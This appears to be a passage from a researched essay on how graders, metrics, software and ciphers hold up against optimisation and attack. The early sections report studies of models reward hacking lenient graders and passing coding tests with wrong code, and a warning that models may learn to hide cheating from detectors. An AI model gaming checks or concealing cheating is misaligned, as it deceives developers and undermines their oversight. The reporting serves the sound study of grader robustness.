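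But a grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. After the model's medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

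This is close to the condition in Neth's theorem, where a metric omits a feature that optimisation can make worse. The strong grader roughly halved the loss of overall quality compared with the weak one, but preventing the rest would require a different rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties or updating the rubrics during training. They ran each version only once and relied on AI judges throughout, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect.

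### Testing a grader before training

Some of a grader's weaknesses show up before anyone trains against it. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how exploitable a grader is, because a model can consistently exploit only systematic errors, not random ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reviews the conflicting evidence. In one study, random errors at rates up to 20% left performance within a point of training with a clean grader. In another, systematic errors led to delay, stagnation or collapse.

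Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could calculate an answer's true quality exactly. A language model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could identify which of the request's ten features had decided the outcome. The researchers then replaced this exact grader with flawed ones. One lenient grader gave credit if the features the model listed were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones.

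Under the lenient grader, the model learned to list almost everything. One of its explanations cited eight features when only three had decided the outcome. The grader's score was 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact grader raised true quality to 0.871.

Before training, the researchers had tested each grader on invented explanations whose true quality they knew. The lenient grader rated the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time. A grader that checked only the final decision did no better than chance, and training against it soon stalled because every answer got full marks. This test and a short trial run predicted what kind of failure each grader would produce, but did not reliably predict how much damage it would do.

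This is more hopeful than Courty and Marschke's view that officials can judge a measure only by trying it, but it depends on knowing the right answer for every test case. Job-training officials would have needed another expensive experiment to learn those answers.

How many exploits an audit finds before launch also depends on how capable the attacker is. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used AI models to look for code changes that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of 49 coding tasks, and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. The tests had not become worse, but a developer who relied on the earlier audit would have greatly underestimated what a stronger model could exploit. Repairing the tests was also risky, because 61.9% of the new tests that AI models wrote to close such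 gaps rejected the official fix.

Developers therefore keep checking graders during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that ran each coding solution's tests in a separate environment and removed project history that could reveal the answer. An AI judge then examined every solution that passed, and any it identified as cheating received no reward. Other AI judges looked for hidden tests that required something the task hadn't mentioned.

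*SimHack* (2026) describes this cycle of exploits and retraining as common practice and warns that some loopholes may survive it. If developers add a cheating detector to the reward, a model may learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping. A fall in detected cheating is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, unless somebody also checks the answers in another way.

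## Software and ciphers: what a long record of attack predicts

Some programs and ciphers have faced skilled attackers for decades, and security researchers have measured whether surviving past attacks predicts surviving future ones. They can do this because people who find security flaws often report them, whereas people who game metrics usually keep quiet. Programs and ciphers are only an analogy for metrics, since breaking one doesn't raise a score.

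### OpenBSD's original code

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined the flaws reported in the seven and a half years after version 2.3 was released in May 1998, and traced each one to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in version 2.3, so the researchers could follow a fixed body of code as it aged.

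Reports of flaws in that original code fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. A model fitted to the dates estimated that the rate fell from about one flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found 68% of the original flaws. That would leave about 40 undiscovered after years of repair by unusually careful developers. Half of the flaws found in the original code had taken at least 2.6 years to find.

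In an earlier, less encouraging study, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter argue that the database behind that study did not reliably record when a flaw first entered a program. But they chose OpenBSD because its developers put so much work into security, and its code may therefore have hardened faster than most.

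Their main difficulty was that flaw reports don't record how many people were looking, for how long or with what skill, so fewer reports can mean either that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020, covering 263 flaws. The number of flaws per line of code fell with almost every release, but in newly added code it went up and down without lasting improvement. OpenBSD therefore got safer mainly because its developers repaired existing code. The newest releases probably look better than they are, because the count includes only flaws found by 2020, and a tenth of those had survived for more than seven years.

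### The quiet period after a release

If attackers always found the easiest flaws first, they would find flaws fastest just after a program's release. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) tested this prediction in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, using 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. They counted only flaws with a demonstrated working attack.

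The median release went 110 days before anyone disclosed such a flaw. In 62% of releases, this first wait was longer than the wait between the first flaw and the second. If people found flaws at a constant rate, that would happen about half the time. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases.

Clark and colleagues call this quiet period a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' need to learn the program. They found that 77% of the first flaws also affected an earlier version, where they had gone unnoticed, so they were not easy to find. The honeymoon was also relatively shorter when the first flaw lay in inherited code, which attackers had already had time to study. But other explanations are possible. A new release has few users at first, which makes it a less attractive target, and the first discovery may draw more attackers to the program.

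The effect also depends on what counts as a first flaw. Some releases contained a flaw that was already public because it affected an older version. When Clark and colleagues included these cases, the median wait fell to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, so the typical release showed no honeymoon.

### How both results can be true

How fast attackers find flaws depends on how many are left and how good the attackers are at finding them. Suppose a new program has 100 flaws. While attackers are still learning how it works, they find 1% of the remaining flaws each month, or about one. Once they know the program well, they find 4%, or about four a month. After repairs leave only 25 flaws, the same attackers again find one a month.

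Discoveries of flaws therefore rise at first and fall later. Clark and colleagues measured the first months after a release, and Ozment and Schechter measured the long decline. Their study of OpenBSD probably began after any quiet period, because its developers had built it from an older system in 1996 and audited it thoroughly before version 2.3. In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith accept that mature systems tend to be more robust, and also that attackers find flaws in them faster than in new ones.

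In the example, one discovery a month can mean 100 flaws that nobody has learned to find or 25 that experts are struggling to find. A low rate of discovery is therefore weak evidence that something new, such as a school test whose contents teachers have not yet learned, has few flaws.

### Old ciphers and Laplace's rule

Cryptographers rely on records of attack even more than software developers do. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. For nearly every cipher in practical use, nobody can prove that a fast attack is impossible, so the best evidence of security is that capable people have tried to find one and failed. Designers therefore publish their ciphers in full and invite attacks, and attackers can win a reputation by breaking them. Cryptographers tend to distrust ciphers that are new or secret.

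This record can still mislead. SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, based on an idea from 2011 and meant to withstand quantum computers. In July 2022, it advanced to the fourth round of a competition run by the standards agency NIST. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single ordinary processor core. They used mathematics that had been in print since the 1990s, but few cryptographers knew it well, so the people who tested SIKE over those eleven years mostly had other expertise.

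A rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how surprising this should have been. Suppose a scheme has some fixed chance p of being broken each year, and every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each year of survival makes high values of p less plausible. Averaging over the values that remain plausible gives

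chance of a break next year = 1/(n + 2)

On this estimate, a scheme that has gone ten years unbroken has a 1/12 chance (about 8%) of being broken in the next year and a 48% chance of being broken in the next ten. After eleven years, as with SIKE, the chance for the next year is 1/13, so among 13 schemes with that record we would expect about one break a year.

The starting assumption is crude, since it gives a new scheme a 50% chance of being broken in its first year. The more important assumption is that next year's attackers will resemble past ones in number, skill and tools. If they do as much work in one year as their predecessors did in k years, the chance of a break becomes k/(n + 1 + k).

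| Years unbroken | Chance of a break in an ordinary year | Chance if attackers do ten years' work in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 10 | 8% | 48% |
| 25 | 4% | 28% |

If new attackers do the same kind of work as earlier ones but faster, every scheme becomes riskier, though older schemes remain safer than newer ones. But if they can find weaknesses that earlier attackers would have missed however long they tried, a scheme's survival so far is little evidence that it lacks those weaknesses, and one that has gone unbroken for 25 years may be no safer against the new attackers than one that has gone unbroken for four.

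### Old software in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. It dated from about the time the first OpenBSD study began, so people had missed it for nearly the whole period that the two studies cover. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. If those tests could not detect the flaw, running the line five million times gave little more evidence that it was secure than running it once.

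Anthropic reported that many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. A search through a large amount of old code will turn up old flaws even if they are rare, so this does not show that old code is worse than new. A fair comparison would count the flaws per line in old and new code after equally thorough searches. The discoveries do change how to read the 2006 estimate that people had found 68% of OpenBSD's original flaws. That estimate was based on the pace of human discoveries, so it could not account for flaws those searchers were unlikely ever to notice.

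The total number of recorded flaws also jumped, from 48,150 in all of 2025 to 97,664 in 2026 by 14 November, according to a count cited in Cornelißen (2026), *100.000 CVEs*. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June and 1,415 in October, according to Dontje (2026), *There's only so much code*. Part of the overall rise comes from changes in record-keeping, because two large cataloguers had expanded their work and filled in old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

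The number of flaws used in attacks grew more slowly than the number discovered. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of flaws used in real attacks rose by 37%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). Old software therefore became more dangerous for users, but by much less than the rise in newly found flaws would suggest.

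The surge reached even carefully maintained programs such as curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads its development, describes its code as among the most heavily audited in the world. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) recounts ending curl's cash rewards for flaw reports in February because worthless AI-written reports were swamping the developers. The reports later returned in large numbers and at much higher quality, though many described ordinary bugs rather than security flaws.

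Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security group whose figures Hinton reports, expect the surge to level off once AI has searched the old code. This would repeat the OpenBSD pattern, with a new kind of searcher running out of flaws it can find. A later model with different abilities could start another surge, much as automated attackers broke agent benchmarks that had been in use for years.

### Old and new ciphers against the same AI

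Two results from the summer of 2026 allow a rough comparison of an old cipher with a new scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in both. The new one, a digital signature scheme called HAWK, had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to the security newsletter qtonicquantum. The AI's attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million (The Hacker News, 2026). The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers, who had known of the attack for weeks, withdrew the scheme within a day of the public announcement.

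The other target was AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind and an American standard since 2001. The AI improved only an attack on a deliberately weakened version of it. This fits Laplace's rule, which would give a scheme unbroken for four years a higher chance of being broken than one unbroken for 25. But this is only one pair, and the two schemes do different jobs. A signature scheme needs a mathematical structure that lets anyone check a signature but not forge one, and that structure may give attackers more to work with, whatever the scheme's age.

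The November results concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids are easy for someone with the secret key and seem very hard for everyone else. Two American standards meant to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that Anthropic published four papers on results found by AI, one describing an attack on structured lattices and three supporting the security of lattice systems.

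A newly formed panel of 21 experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the attack. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take a large quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Older attacks need much less computation and are already far from feasible.

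The attack matters because the work it requires grows more slowly than cryptographers had expected. They thought the work of breaking such a scheme would rise roughly exponentially with the size of its structured parts, n, but the new attack's work grows more like n raised to the power log n. Ignoring constant factors, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but raises n to the power log₂ n only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The constant factors are so large that the attack is useless at today's sizes, but the panel expects improvements soon and does not know whether they will threaten the standards. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

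Laplace's rule does not account for this kind of news. It counts 2026 as one more unbroken year for the standards, so it rates them slightly safer even though experts have become more worried. Human attackers had already produced similar warnings. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) recalls that a well-known 2012 paper based its security proof on the hardness of certain problems about "ideal" lattices, a highly structured kind. The blog argues that later attacks were so damaging that no expert would now recommend relying on those problems. A record of attack is more informative if it includes partial successes as well as complete breaks.

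The record should also include failed attacks. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on the main unstructured lattice systems, with or without a quantum computer, and the panel treated this as meaningful evidence for their security. A strong attacker's failure may count for more than another year of attempts by weaker ones, but how much more depends on how hard the attacker tried. The panel therefore asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which attacks failed against which systems, and how much effort they spent on each. Ozment and Schechter lacked that information for OpenBSD. With it, researchers could measure a cipher's record by the effort spent trying to break it instead of by its age.
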